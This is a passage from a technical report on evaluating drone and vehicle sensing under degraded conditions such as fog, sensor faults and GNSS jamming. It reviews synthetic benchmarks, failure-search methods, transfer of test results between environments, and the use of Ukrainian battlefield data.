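Injection is easier to standardise when the data are plain series of numbers. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuViS-C, a benchmark for software that uses sensor readings to estimate a quantity that isn't measured directly, such as a racing car's sideways speed. The benchmark includes nine datasets from six fields. It covers ten kinds of sensor failure, including a constant offset, a slow drift, noise and a stuck reading. Each test corrupts one sensor at one of 20 severity levels. At the highest level, an offset is three times the standard deviation of that sensor's normal readings.

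The main score is the average error under corruption divided by the error on clean data:

relative error = (average error over all failures, sensors and severities) / (clean error)

A relative error of 1 means no deterioration. The neural network ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data but the least robust, with a relative error of 2.11. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 1.28 with no special training. Training another network on deliberately difficult inputs reduced its relative error from 1.72 to 1.25 but made it less accurate on clean data.

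The averages hide some severe failures. Brandt and colleagues report that every model had at least one combination of sensor and failure on which it did worse than a rule that always predicts the training average. The models' ranking also changed between datasets. By average error under corruption, ModernTCN was the best of nine models at estimating heart rate and the worst at estimating tyre temperature. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that was robust on someone else's benchmark will be robust on a drone.

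More encouragingly, a network trained with randomly missing sensors had a relative error of only 1.03 when the failed sensor was known and the software replaced its reading with the training average. This result depends on detecting the failure, and a slow drift is much harder to detect than a dead sensor.

### Ten seconds without GNSS

Navigation researchers often inject a simple fault by deleting satellite (GNSS) data. In *BLENDS*, Cohen and Klein (2026) tested software that reconstructs a drone's path after a flight. They withheld GNSS measurements for ten seconds at a random point in each of two test flights over a desert in Israel. Their method reduced the average position error from 5.3 to 4.4 m on one flight and from 3.2 to 2.4 m on the other.

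These errors cover the entire flights, but the two gaps make up only about 20 seconds of the 4.8 minutes. Cohen and Klein explain that their method also learned to correct the usual offset of the drone's GNSS receiver, which probably accounts for much of the gain. The software uses data from after the gap, so it couldn't have helped the drone in flight.

Even a test that scored only the gap would differ from jamming. Deletion leaves the navigation filter with an accurate position and speed at the moment the data stop. With the accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s² used earlier, the position is then off by only 2.5 m after ten seconds. As a drone approaches a jammer, its receiver may keep reporting positions for a while, but with growing errors. If the filter accepts them, it could enter the gap with a position error of 3 m and a speed error of 0.5 m/s. If all the errors point the same way, the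 total after ten seconds is

3 + 0.5 × 10 + ½ × 0.05 × 10² = 10.5 m

or about four times as much. The gap may also outlast the jamming, because the receiver has to find the satellites again.

Deletion also removes evidence that a monitor could use to detect jamming. Marata and colleagues describe methods that detect interference at each stage of a receiver, from the automatic gain control behind the antenna to the final position. If a log contains only positions, deleting some of them can't show whether a monitor would have detected the jamming ten seconds earlier.

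If a jammer also covers the frequencies of the drone's control link, the pilot loses contact just as the drone loses its position. Some drones receive corrections for their satellite position by radio, and those could stop as well. A fallback that relies on a remote pilot would pass the deletion test but fail in the field if the control link is jammed too.

Deletion still reproduces some events faithfully. The Zurich drone's receiver probably lost power abruptly, and deletion imitates that almost exactly. To imitate jamming, a team should add errors before the gap, lower the recorded signal quality to match, delay the recovery and cut any radio links within the jammer's range. Recordings from an open-air trial can supply realistic values for most of these changes.

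### Simulated roads and simulated radio

A full simulator calculates what each sensor would receive, so a team can change one condition while keeping everything else the same. It can also run closed-loop tests without risking a real crash. Both large driving datasets described here come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

Sun, Segu and colleagues, in *SHIFT*, simulated 4,850 drives with 2.5 million labelled frames. In 600 of the drives, conditions change gradually, for example from clear to foggy, which is useful for testing how a system handles the onset of an event. The researchers trained models on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions:

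| Task (score out of 100) | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel | 83.6 | 62.4 | 54.6 | 42.8 |
| Detecting objects | 46.9 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 15.4 |

Rain was worse than fog for labelling pixels, but fog was far worse for detecting objects, so a ranking of weather by difficulty applies only to a particular task. Adapting the pixel-labelling model to unlabelled rainy images raised its score to 61.0, while adapting it to foggy ones lowered its score to 59.1.

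FogDrive, from Panwar and colleagues, has 666 simulated scenes, half of them at night. Each scene has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. All four versions contain the same vehicles in the same places, so any difference in score comes from the fog. The table gives a camera detector's average precision, again out of 100.

| Training and input | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
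|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 69.2 | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| The same, after the best fog-removal method | – | 62.7 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Trained on fog of the same density | – | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 61% of its score in the thickest fog, and training on foggy images recovered most of that loss. Using software to remove the fog from images before detection helped less, because software can't restore information that never reached the camera. In separate lidar tests, training on a mixture of fog densities usually worked better than training on one.

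The assumptions in a simulator limit what a test can find. Panwar and colleagues left the radar data in FogDrive free of fog because radar's 4 mm waves are much longer than fog droplets, which measure at most about 0.04 mm. This choice is reasonable, but it prevents FogDrive from revealing a weakness in the radar. Adding radar to a camera and lidar system raised its score by about one point at each fog density, with the smallest gain in the thickest fog. FogDrive also has no pedestrians or cyclists, so its scores apply only to detecting larger vehicles.

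S-ICDF, the dataset from Wielenberg and colleagues, simulates radio interference in an industrial hall. A moving set of antennas receives one of 102 interference signals, and the simulator traces the reflections from metal walls and shelves. A neural network identified the broad class of signal in 99.89% of cases but the exact type in only 71.99%. It often confused medium and slow frequency sweeps. Each recorded snapshot has 1,024 samples at a bandwidth of 100 MHz, so it should last about 10 microseconds. A medium sweep takes 250 microseconds and a slow one 2,500, so a snapshot covers only a small part of either.

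The network's training and test data came from the same simulator, so the 99.89% does not show how well the network would perform on a real jammer. Some simulated results also depend on settings that have no counterpart in a real hall. One standard method found the direction of the source with an error of 0.84° when the simulator followed signals through up to five reflections, and 2.35° when the limit was two. A real signal has no such limit, so only measurements in a real hall could show which setting gives the better estimate.

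### Generated scenes

Generative models learn patterns from recorded footage and use them to produce new images or video. A tester can supply a road layout and ask for dense fog at dusk, or change the weather in an existing clip. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, and the chip maker Nvidia have both built such models. The results can look more natural than a conventional simulator's because the model has learned textures and lighting from real camera footage.

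The events that testers most need are also rare in the training footage, so a generative model has few examples to learn from. Its images may also not match their labels. If a tester asks for a pedestrian in fog and the model leaves the pedestrian out, a detector that correctly reports an empty road will fail the test. Similarly, if the tester requests 50 m visibility, the image may not have it.

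Testers can check this using the fog formula. In uniform fog, the logarithm of contrast should fall linearly with distance, and the slope gives the fog's density. If distant signs in a generated image are clearer than near ones, the fog is not physically realistic. Checking several sensors is harder, since the camera image, lidar points and radar echoes must all match the same objects in the same weather.

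Marata and colleagues suggest using generative networks to produce extra training data for rare types of radio interference. This data could help a detector cope with variations on known signals, but a team would still need to test the detector on real recordings.

### Searching for failures

When a team can produce events easily, it has to choose which ones to run. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 random simulated flights to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 flights. Automated search instead concentrates on the cases most likely to cause a failure.

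Evolutionary search runs a batch of random cases and scores how badly each one went. It keeps the worst cases, combines and slightly alters their settings to make a new batch, and repeats the process. *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software* (Hickey and Vlahopoulos) applied this method to a simulated military convoy in which one vehicle followed another. The search set the start, duration and size of three GPS attacks, which blocked the data, shifted the reported position or made it drift. It scored each run against one without an attack, using measures such as distance from the path, speeding and jerky movement.

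By the last round, an offset of 1.1 m combined with a drift of 0.1 m/s was enough to cause failure. After 30 seconds, such an attack would put the reported position 4.1 m from the true one. The search found many more failures than random injection. The failures it found included leaving the path, falling too far behind, running out of time and completing the route badly, so not all would be crashes.

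These numbers are small. Cohen and Klein give 2 to 5 m as the typical error of ordinary GNSS, so the initial offset wouldn't stand out from normal error. Engineers can use this result now, for instance by making the following vehicle check its GPS position against its measured distance from the leader.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, looks for the most likely way to fail. It treats a simulation as a series of small disturbances and rewards the search for causing a failure with disturbances that are as probable as possible. Suppose the disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution. The probability density of a sequence is then proportional to

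exp(−½ (z₁² + z₂² + …))

where each z is a disturbance measured in standard deviations. A single disturbance of 5 followed by nine of zero gives exp(−12.5). Ten disturbances of 1 give exp(−5), which is about 1,800 times as large, and they add up to twice the total error. The search will therefore favour a run of small errors in the same direction over one dramatic jump, provided both cause a failure.

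Neither method estimates how often failures happen. An evolutionary search steers its runs toward conditions that cause failures, so a 50% failure rate in its last 200 runs does not indicate the rate in service. The 1.1 m attack could be common or very rare. Natural frequency also matters less for deliberate attacks, because a capable attacker can search for weaknesses too. A search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

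Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur, using the same P/Q weights as the enriched test set earlier. Suppose a drone fails whenever a normally distributed disturbance exceeds 4 standard deviations, which happens about 32 times in a million. Estimating this rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 3.2 million ordinary simulations. If the team shifts the centre of the distribution to 4 standard deviations, about half the runs fail, and about 450 runs are enough.

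The saving depends on knowing the natural distribution and where the failures are. If the drone also fails below −4, the shifted sample will almost never include such a case. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and nothing in the results will show the error. A team can reduce this risk by drawing some cases from the natural distribution and some from every region where a search has found failures.

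### Whether a synthetic pass predicts a real one

All these methods rely on an argument that test reports seldom spell out:

1. The synthetic event degrades the information the system uses in the same way as the real event.
2. The test includes the onset, combinations and range of severity that occur in service.
3. The system hasn't simply learned the peculiarities of the synthetic data.
4. A system that would fail in the real event will therefore usually fail in the synthetic one.
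5. So passing the synthetic test is evidence that the system would pass the real one.

Realistic appearance does little to support premise 1, because an image can look right to a person, or score well on similarity, and still misrepresent what a detector needs. Panwar and colleagues compared fog-removal methods by how closely their output matched the clear image and by how well a detector performed on it. A modern neural network trained on FogDrive came much closer to the clear images than a simple method from 2009, by 10 to 13 dB. Yet the detector did no better on the network's output at any of the three fog densities, and did slightly worse at two of them.

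Premise 2 is false for many current tests. MuViS-C corrupts one sensor at a time, and the ten-second deletion has no onset. Premise 3 is doubtful whenever training and test data come from the same generator. In FogDrive, the detector trained on fog scored 71.6 at 100 m visibility, higher than its counterpart's 69.2 in clear air. Panwar and colleagues suggest that uniform fog hides distracting background while all the labelled vehicles remain visible. Real fog is patchier, so it may not help a detector in the same way.

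Premise 4 has some direct evidence. Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with BDD100K, a large set of real driving footage, and found that models trained in clear weather deteriorated in a similar pattern on both. This supports using a simulator to identify which conditions are likely to cause trouble, but it is much weaker evidence of how much performance will drop or whether a particular car will detect a particular pedestrian.

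In WeatherBench, Guan and colleagues trained three image-restoration models on their staged pairs and again on a mixture of synthetic sets, then tested both versions on three other collections. Training on the staged pairs improved the match to the clean images by 0.27 to 0.59 dB, or about 6 to 13% less squared error. On a second measure of similarity, one of the three models did worse with the staged pairs. The gains are small, and the FogDrive results give little reason to expect them to improve detection.

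The test images also weaken the claim that these results show real-world performance. The haze in one collection, Dense-Haze, came from haze machines, and most of another, Snow100K, consists of photographs with artificial snow added. The study therefore suggests that physical staging makes somewhat better training data than a mixture of synthetic sets, but it doesn't establish that either kind of data predicts performance in natural weather.

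Newer tools for lidar and radar still need this validation. Possenti and colleagues leave a comparison with real rain and snow to future work, and Panwar and colleagues say that researchers should confirm results from FogDrive on real measurements before applying them to real fog.

A direct check would pair each real event with a synthetic copy. The Boreas drives suit this because they repeat the same route in different weather. A team could add artificial snow to a clear drive and compare the results with those from a snowy drive on the same road, allowing for differences in traffic.

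Suppose the team has 40 such pairs, and the system fails in 20 of the real events and passes the other 20. In the synthetic copies of the 20 real failures, it fails 12 and passes 8. In the copies of the 20 real passes, it passes 18 and fails 2. Of its 26 synthetic passes, 18 therefore correspond to real passes, so a synthetic pass raises the chance of a real pass from 50% to 69%, which is useful but far from proof. A synthetic failure is more informative here, since 12 of the 14 correspond to real failures. With numbers like these, the operator should treat simulated failures as good leads for repair and keep its few recorded events for deciding whether the drone is safe to fly.

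## Transfer of data and test results between environments

An operator whose own test sites produce two severe events a year will want to borrow evidence from elsewhere. The source might be another region, another company's drones or last winter's flights. Each is a different operating environment, meaning the place, season, equipment and task, plus any adversary. People who say that evidence "transfers" from environment A to environment B can mean any of three things:

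- Data transfer: training on data from A improves a system in B.
- Score transfer: a system's score in A predicts its score in B.
- Ranking transfer: a system that beats another in A also beats it in B.

Suppose two landing systems rely on cameras. On the coast, 70% of fog events are light, 25% medium and 5% dense. In an inland valley, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The failure rate at each density is the same in both places.

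| | Light | Medium | Dense | Coast overall | Valley overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1% | 5% | 30% | 3.45% | 13.8% |
| System 2 | 3% | 5% | 10% | 3.85% | 6.4% |

System 1 is slightly better on the coast but fails twice as often in the valley, so neither the overall score nor the ranking transfers. The coast's recordings may still be useful for training. If training on them reduces System 1's failure rate in dense fog from 30% to 20% in both places, its overall failure rate in the valley drops from 13.8% to 9.8%. A ranking can also transfer when the scores do not. For example, if a cheaper camera lowers every system's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same but all the old scores are wrong.

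### When reweighting is enough

The valley figure for System 1 comes from the coast's failure rates and the valley's mix of fog:

0.30 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.40 × 30% = 13.8%

This is the importance weighting used earlier for enriched test sets, applied to a new location. It works only if the failure rate at each severity is the same in both locations, which is a strong assumption. Suppose half of the coast's dense fog came at night, when System 1 fails 50% of the time, and half by day, when it fails 10% of the time, for an average of 30%. If the valley's dense fog always comes by day, the true overall failure rate in the valley is 5.8%, and if it always comes at night, 21.8%. The operator could fix this by treating day and night as separate conditions, but only if it knew that darkness mattered and had logged whether it was dark.

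Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty from small samples. Only 10 of 200 coast events would involve dense fog, and three failures in 10 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Because dense fog makes up 40% of the valley's events, this uncertainty alone gives the valley estimate a range of about 4.5% to 28%.

If B contains a condition that A lacks, weighting A's results cannot account for it. Suppose dust causes 10% of the valley's events and none of the coast's. The fog events contribute 0.9 × 13.8%, or 12.4%, and the dust events contribute between 0% and 10%. The operator can state the range, 12.4% to 22.4%, but needs dust tests to narrow it.

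### A bound on the error in a new environment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how much worse a classifier can do in B than in A. For any model h from a chosen family of models,

error_B(h) ≤ error_A(h) + ½ d(A, B) + λ

The term ½ d(A, B) measures how different the two environments are relative to this family of models. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree in A and how often they disagree in B. The term λ is the lowest sum of error in A and error in B that any single model in the family can achieve.

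To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In B, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in B exceeds their rate in A by at most ½ d(A, B), and in A they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these steps gives the bound.

Disagreement doesn't depend on the right answers, so engineers can estimate d from unlabelled recordings, but they can't measure λ without labels from B. Suppose the sensor readings have exactly the same distribution in both environments, but the right answer differs for 20% of them, as might happen with well-made spoofing. Then d is zero, but λ is at least 20%, because every model is wrong about those readings in one environment or the other. The unlabelled data would not reveal this error.

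The bound is also loose. If the error in A is 1%, ½ d is 0.3 and λ is 0.02, it guarantees only that the error in B is at most 33%, when the true error might be 2%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) points out that bounds of this type limit the gap between two scores but do not predict a trend within that limit. This makes them a poor guide for an operator choosing between systems.

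### Two jamming sites on one island

Jammertest 2025, an outdoor trial in Norway, allows an unusually direct test of transfer. Heublein and colleagues recorded in parallel at two areas on the same island, using the same two types of receiver, one with a single antenna and the other with a four-element array. Area 1 lay around a village community house, and Area 2 was a car park with surveyed reference points. The task was to identify the type of interference and estimate its bandwidth and strength.

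They first compared 17 neural network designs on data pooled from both areas. Several classified the type correctly in about 98% of cases or more, and ResNet had one of the best balances across all three tasks. They then trained the selected design on each area separately. The table gives its percentage accuracy in classifying the type, excluding the weakest jamming.

| Training data | Single antenna, Area 1 | Single antenna, Area 2 | Array, Area 1 | Array, Area 2 |
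|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 99.6 | 21.9 | 99.4 | 4.6 |
| Area 2 | 15.7 | 98.1 | 4.3 | 99.3 |
| Both | 99.6 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 99.0 |

Random guessing among the eight types would be right 12.5% of the time, so the array's cross-area results are worse than guessing. Including the weak jamming raises the two figures for training in Area 1 and testing in Area 2 to 37.2% and 17.0%. The other estimates also became much less accurate. For the single antenna, a network trained in Area 1 to do all three tasks had a bandwidth error of 0.2 to 0.3 MHz in Area 1 and 14 to 15 MHz in Area 2.

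Heublein and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the transmitted signals, the surroundings and the receiving conditions. Area 2 had chirps (signals whose frequency sweeps rapidly) and triangular signals, which were missing or rare in Area 1. The network classified them as the closest type it had been trained on.

According to their published counts, the array's test set for Area 2 has 2,663 samples when weak jamming is included, and 1,798 of them are chirps or triangular signals. A network trained on Area 1 had no examples of these types, so it could hardly score more than 32%. It scored 17%, which is equivalent to about half of the samples whose types it had seen. The missing types therefore explain most of the fall from 99%, but the network also did much worse on types it had seen. Some errors may only reflect different labels, since Area 1 had signals labelled "sweep" and a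 chirp is a kind of sweep.

The 99% scores may also be inflated. They come from an 80/20 split of each area's data, and if that split put parts of the same transmission in both the training and test sets, the network may have trained on near-copies of its test samples.

Training on both areas gave high scores in both, which Heublein and colleagues count as a clear benefit. The right test of data transfer, however, is to compare training on Area 2 alone with training on both areas. For networks that only classified the type, adding Area 1 changed the Area 2 score by no more than 0.3 points. For those that did all three tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 10.8. Area 1's data therefore seldom helped much in Area 2, and most of the benefit of pooling came from including Area 2's own data. Whether designs would rank the same in both areas remains unknown, because the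 cross-area test covered only the selected design.

A further experiment tested networks trained on older datasets against the Jammertest recordings. Three datasets recorded in the same indoor hall, with the same family of single-antenna receivers but different amplifiers, gave accuracies of 54%, 57% and 83%. Data from an open field gave 79%, and simulated data alone gave 38%. The 29-point spread among the indoor sets shows that location alone does not explain how well data transfers. Part of the variation may come from how the team mapped the older sets' much finer categories onto the Jammertest types.

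### Adapting a detector without labels from the new place

Jamming is illegal without a permit, so teams that want to detect jammers on public roads usually have to train their detectors on data from elsewhere. In *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2024) recorded interference in an indoor hall, in the Austrian Alps, and at a monitoring station they built beside a German motorway. Networks trained on the indoor data were ineffective when tested on the motorway data.

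Domain adaptation tries to close such gaps using labelled data from the source, here the hall or the Alps, and unlabelled data from the target, here the motorway. A network first turns each recording into a list of numbers called features, and then classifies the features. Training reduces a combined loss:

loss = classification error on the source + α × distance between source and target features

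The constant α sets how strongly training penalizes the distance between the two sets of features. Methods differ mainly in how they measure that distance. The simplest compares the average features from each environment. Deep CORAL compares the covariances of the features. DANN, a domain-adversarial neural network, trains a second network to tell the two environments apart while the first learns features that make this harder.

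The team tried 24 such methods on data from low-cost sensors, where the task was only to decide whether interference was present. The highest accuracy on the motorway was 90% when starting from indoor hall data and 80% when starting from Alps data.

These figures are hard to interpret because jamming on the motorway was so rare. In the more detailed recordings from the same station, only 253 of nearly 200,000 samples contained interference, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 99.9% of the time. If the low-cost data were similarly imbalanced, a detector with 90% accuracy would be less accurate than one that never raised an alarm. Heublein and colleagues recommend a score for the motorway that gives more weight to missed interference, but they report their main results for domain adaptation as accuracies.

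The imbalance could also distort training. The indoor data were evenly divided between jammed and clean samples, so a method that forces the motorway features to match the indoor distribution may push many clean motorway samples towards the region that the network has learned to classify as jammed. This reduces d in the earlier bound but can increase λ.

Each of these methods has settings, such as α, and it is hard to know which choices work on the motorway without labels from there. The study compared choosing settings by performance on source data, on a large labelled target set and on a few labelled target samples, and found the few samples adequate. The best version of "unsupervised" adaptation therefore still needs some labels.

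Researchers have studied the problem of choosing settings for longer in domain generalisation, a neighbouring field where developers train on several environments to prepare for one they have no data from. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to select the final model. They re-ran the leading methods under equal conditions on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched them. A team with a new adaptation method should therefore compare it with a well-tuned ordinary network that has had the same data and the same number of tuning attempts.

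### Driving in bad weather: place, season and sensor

Driving studies often change several things at once, so it is worth separating what each result can show.

Gohari and colleagues used one car with one set of cameras on all the routes, which makes their results useful for studying a change of place. They tested YOLOv8, a fast detector suited to cars; Co-DETR, a larger and slower detector; and SAM3, a very large general-purpose image model. The table gives average precision in fog, out of 100, before any extra training.

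| Route | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 16.8 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Residential | 26.4 | 42.4 | 45.4 |
| Campus | 36.7 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Rural | 53.1 | 78.1 | 73.1 |

The scores did not transfer between environments here. YOLOv8 scored three times as high in fog on the rural route as on the highway. The ranking transferred in part. YOLOv8 came last everywhere, but Co-DETR and SAM3 swapped places between the highway and the rural route. Each score is based on only 30 images, so the five-point gap between them on the rural route could easily be chance. The 13-point gap on the highway is harder to attribute to chance. Both sets of images are labelled "fog", but the fog may have been thicker on the highway.

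The effect of the weather also depended on the route. From direct sunlight to fog, YOLOv8's score fell by 18 points on the highway but rose by 4 on the rural route. An engineer who used the change measured on one route to predict the fog score on the other from its sunny score would have been wrong by 22 points.

Gohari and colleagues then fine-tuned YOLOv8 on labels SAM3 had produced, and its score in highway fog rose by 28.7 points. The training and test frames came from the same recordings, so this gain isn't evidence that data transfers between places. The drop that Poh and colleagues found in Pittsburgh when they left that city out of the training data is better evidence about the effect of place.

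Yan and colleagues first trained a vision-language model on clear-weather scenes, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on scenes with fog, rain, sleet and snow. They report better results in all three skills they tested: judging what the sensors can observe, locating objects and choosing safe actions. The final gain alone doesn't establish that clear-weather data transfer to fog, because it reflects both training stages and the second included fog. The training and test data also include scenes from the same drives.

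Seasons differ in more than weather, since even a dry winter day brings low sun, bare trees and pedestrians in thick coats. To isolate the effect of season, a study would keep the car, sensors and route fixed, train on one part of the year and test on another. The year of Boreas drives would suit this.

Measuring the effect of a change of sensor requires recording with both sensors in the same place at the same time. The speed-trap team did this for radio by placing two kinds of antenna side by side in the indoor hall, and the same chirp produced visibly different patterns in the two recordings. In part of *Boreas Road Trip*, the car carried two lidars, so researchers could run a similar test for driving by training a detector on data from one lidar and testing it on data from the other, with identical traffic and weather.

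### Accuracy on the line

A 2021 study by Miller and colleagues suggested that model rankings transfer between environments. They trained more than 3,000 varied image models and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed from it. On most pairs of datasets, the models' two accuracies fell almost exactly on a line. For small photographs with and without artificial fog, the line explained 99% of the variation among 790 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

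The line appears once each accuracy passes through the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in B) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in A)

With invented values of a = −0.8 and b = 1, models that score 90%, 95% and 98% in A would score 68%, 80% and 90% in B. The scores fall sharply, but the models keep the same ranking, and the best model in A loses the least. A tester with labelled results in B for a few models could fit the line and predict the other models' scores.

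The pattern had exceptions from the start. It did not hold when the images were degraded with random noise instead of fog, or for a set of tissue samples from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the hospitals they were trained on ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at a new hospital. The new hospital used different staining and imaging methods, a change much like switching to a new sensor.

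*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) later showed the opposite pattern on some real datasets, where models with better accuracy in the training environment had worse accuracy elsewhere. Anyone who selects models by their accuracy in the training environment will then unknowingly reject the ones that work best elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proved for simple linear classifiers that noisy data combined with nuisance features can cause this reversal, and demonstrated it on real datasets. A nuisance feature is a detail with no bearing on the right answer, such as the background hiss of one particular receiver.

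An average can also hide a reversal. Suppose three detectors score 80%, 90% and 95% at home, and that in the new place 80% of the images are clear and 20% have low sun:

| Detector | Home | New place, clear | New place, low sun | New place, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 45% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 30% | 76% |

Overall scores in a new environment can rise with scores in the home environment while performance in low sun gets steadily worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches standard test sets for groups of examples in which higher accuracy at home predicts lower accuracy elsewhere. The groups it found sometimes made up more than half of a test set.

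A search like this could simply collect difficult images. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing difficulty with reliance on misleading patterns. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a strong linear correlation between accuracy in the original and new environments leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

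For degraded sensing, the line gives at most a reason to expect that a very poor detector will stay poor in a new environment. The 2021 study applied artificial fog to small photographs of single objects, and the results on tissue samples suggest that the line may not hold when the equipment changes.

### Predicting performance without labels

Labels from a new environment are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. One way is to average the system's reported confidence. If a detector is well calibrated, it is right in 80% of the cases in which it reports 80% confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Another is to train several copies of a model and measure how often they agree. A third is to look for changes in the mix of answers, such as a detector suddenly reporting half as many pedestrians.

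All of these can go wrong in a new place. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that most methods take their evidence only from the model being tested, whose predictions may be biased by the shift in data. It proposes adding a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as a second source of evidence.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, includes a more encouraging result for agreement. The theory behind agreement assumes calibrated models, but on two unfamiliar image sets where the models were badly calibrated, agreement still had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with true accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Rank correlation shows only that accuracy rose with agreement, though, and would be the same if every estimate were 20 points too high. The methods also fail on data whose subgroups carry strong spurious correlations,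 which is where a warning would be most valuable.

When sensing is degraded, models can agree and all be wrong. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, five detectors can all confidently report an empty road, and a foundation model given the same image may well agree with them. The speed-trap study shows how this can happen with radio data. On indoor recordings, when four networks agreed on the type of interference, they were right 99.98% of the time. But networks trained on the motorway data with only 10% of the labels mostly reported no interference, so four such networks could agree and all miss it. Comparing a camera with a radar is more useful than comparing two camera models, because the radar data may contain the information missing from the image.

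### Testing on held-out environments

Label-free estimates can help decide where to look first. To support a claim about a new environment, the invented drone operator needs tests that imitate the move to it, which means holding out whole sites, devices and seasons instead of random flights. It should first change one thing at a time, then everything together. The results might look like this:

| Test conditions | Events handled safely |
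|---|---|
| Familiar site, receiver and season | 95% |
| New site only | 90% |
| New receiver only | 88% |
| New season only | 93% |
| All three new | 70% |

If the separate losses of 5, 7 and 2 points added up, the result would be 81%. The actual result is 70%, so the changes cause a larger loss together than the sum of their separate losses. If the next expansion involves a new site, a new receiver and the first winter of flying, 70% is the relevant figure.

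The operator can learn more from its 17 training and validation sites by training on 16, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each site, leaving the frozen test set untouched. If the 17 scores average 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the average is about 82% to 88%, but the interval for the next site's score is 74% to 96%. The wider interval is the relevant one when opening a site, and it still assumes that the new site is similar to the others.

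The report should give the result for the worst group as well as the average, because averaging hides failures like the low-sun ones in the earlier example. However, the worst score is unreliable when groups are small. If five sites have ten events each and the true success rate is 80% at all of them, there is a 47% chance that at least one site will score 60% or less. The report should therefore include the number of events and an uncertainty interval with the worst score, and the operator should repeat the test at that site before redesigning anything.

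Tuning a system to improve its worst group is riskier still. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two validation samples for each minority group. Validation scores overestimated test performance and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. With so few samples, a model can look perfect by chance. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both samples right. Among 20 such models with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one does so is 99.7%.

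The operator should collect a small labelled sample in the target environment before relying on results from elsewhere. Twenty dense-fog events in the valley would provide a rough check on whether the coast's failure rate of 30% carries over. If it does, the operator should expect about six failures, and ten or more would occur less than 5% of the time. The check is weak, since a true rate of 50% would produce fewer than ten failures 41% of the time. Twenty samples would be enough to detect a drop in performance as large as the one between the two Jammertest areas, but not a modest one.

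If the operator uses the same labels to choose settings for domain adaptation and to test the chosen version, the test score will be too high. With 40 labelled events from the valley, it could use 15 to choose the settings and keep 25 for the final test, taking the two groups from different days so that the same bank of fog doesn't appear in both.

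## Ukrainian battlefield data as test data for other settings

An operator with too few severe events for testing might use data from Ukraine, where drones fly through jamming, smoke and bad weather every day. Since January 2026, the Ukrainian government has been giving outside developers access to some of its battlefield recordings, mainly to train military software. It is less clear whether these recordings could be used to test a delivery drone in another country or an ally's drone on another front.

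### What Ukraine has offered, and to whom

Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, first announced the plan in January, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*. That month Ukraine launched Brave1 Dataroom, a secure computing environment built on software from the American company Palantir. Ukrainian developers can use it to train, test and validate models on visual and thermal recordings of flying objects, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, the ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

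On 12 March Fedorov announced a platform for allies. He described its contents as millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The platform, Avengers Labs, now holds 5 million annotated frames. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

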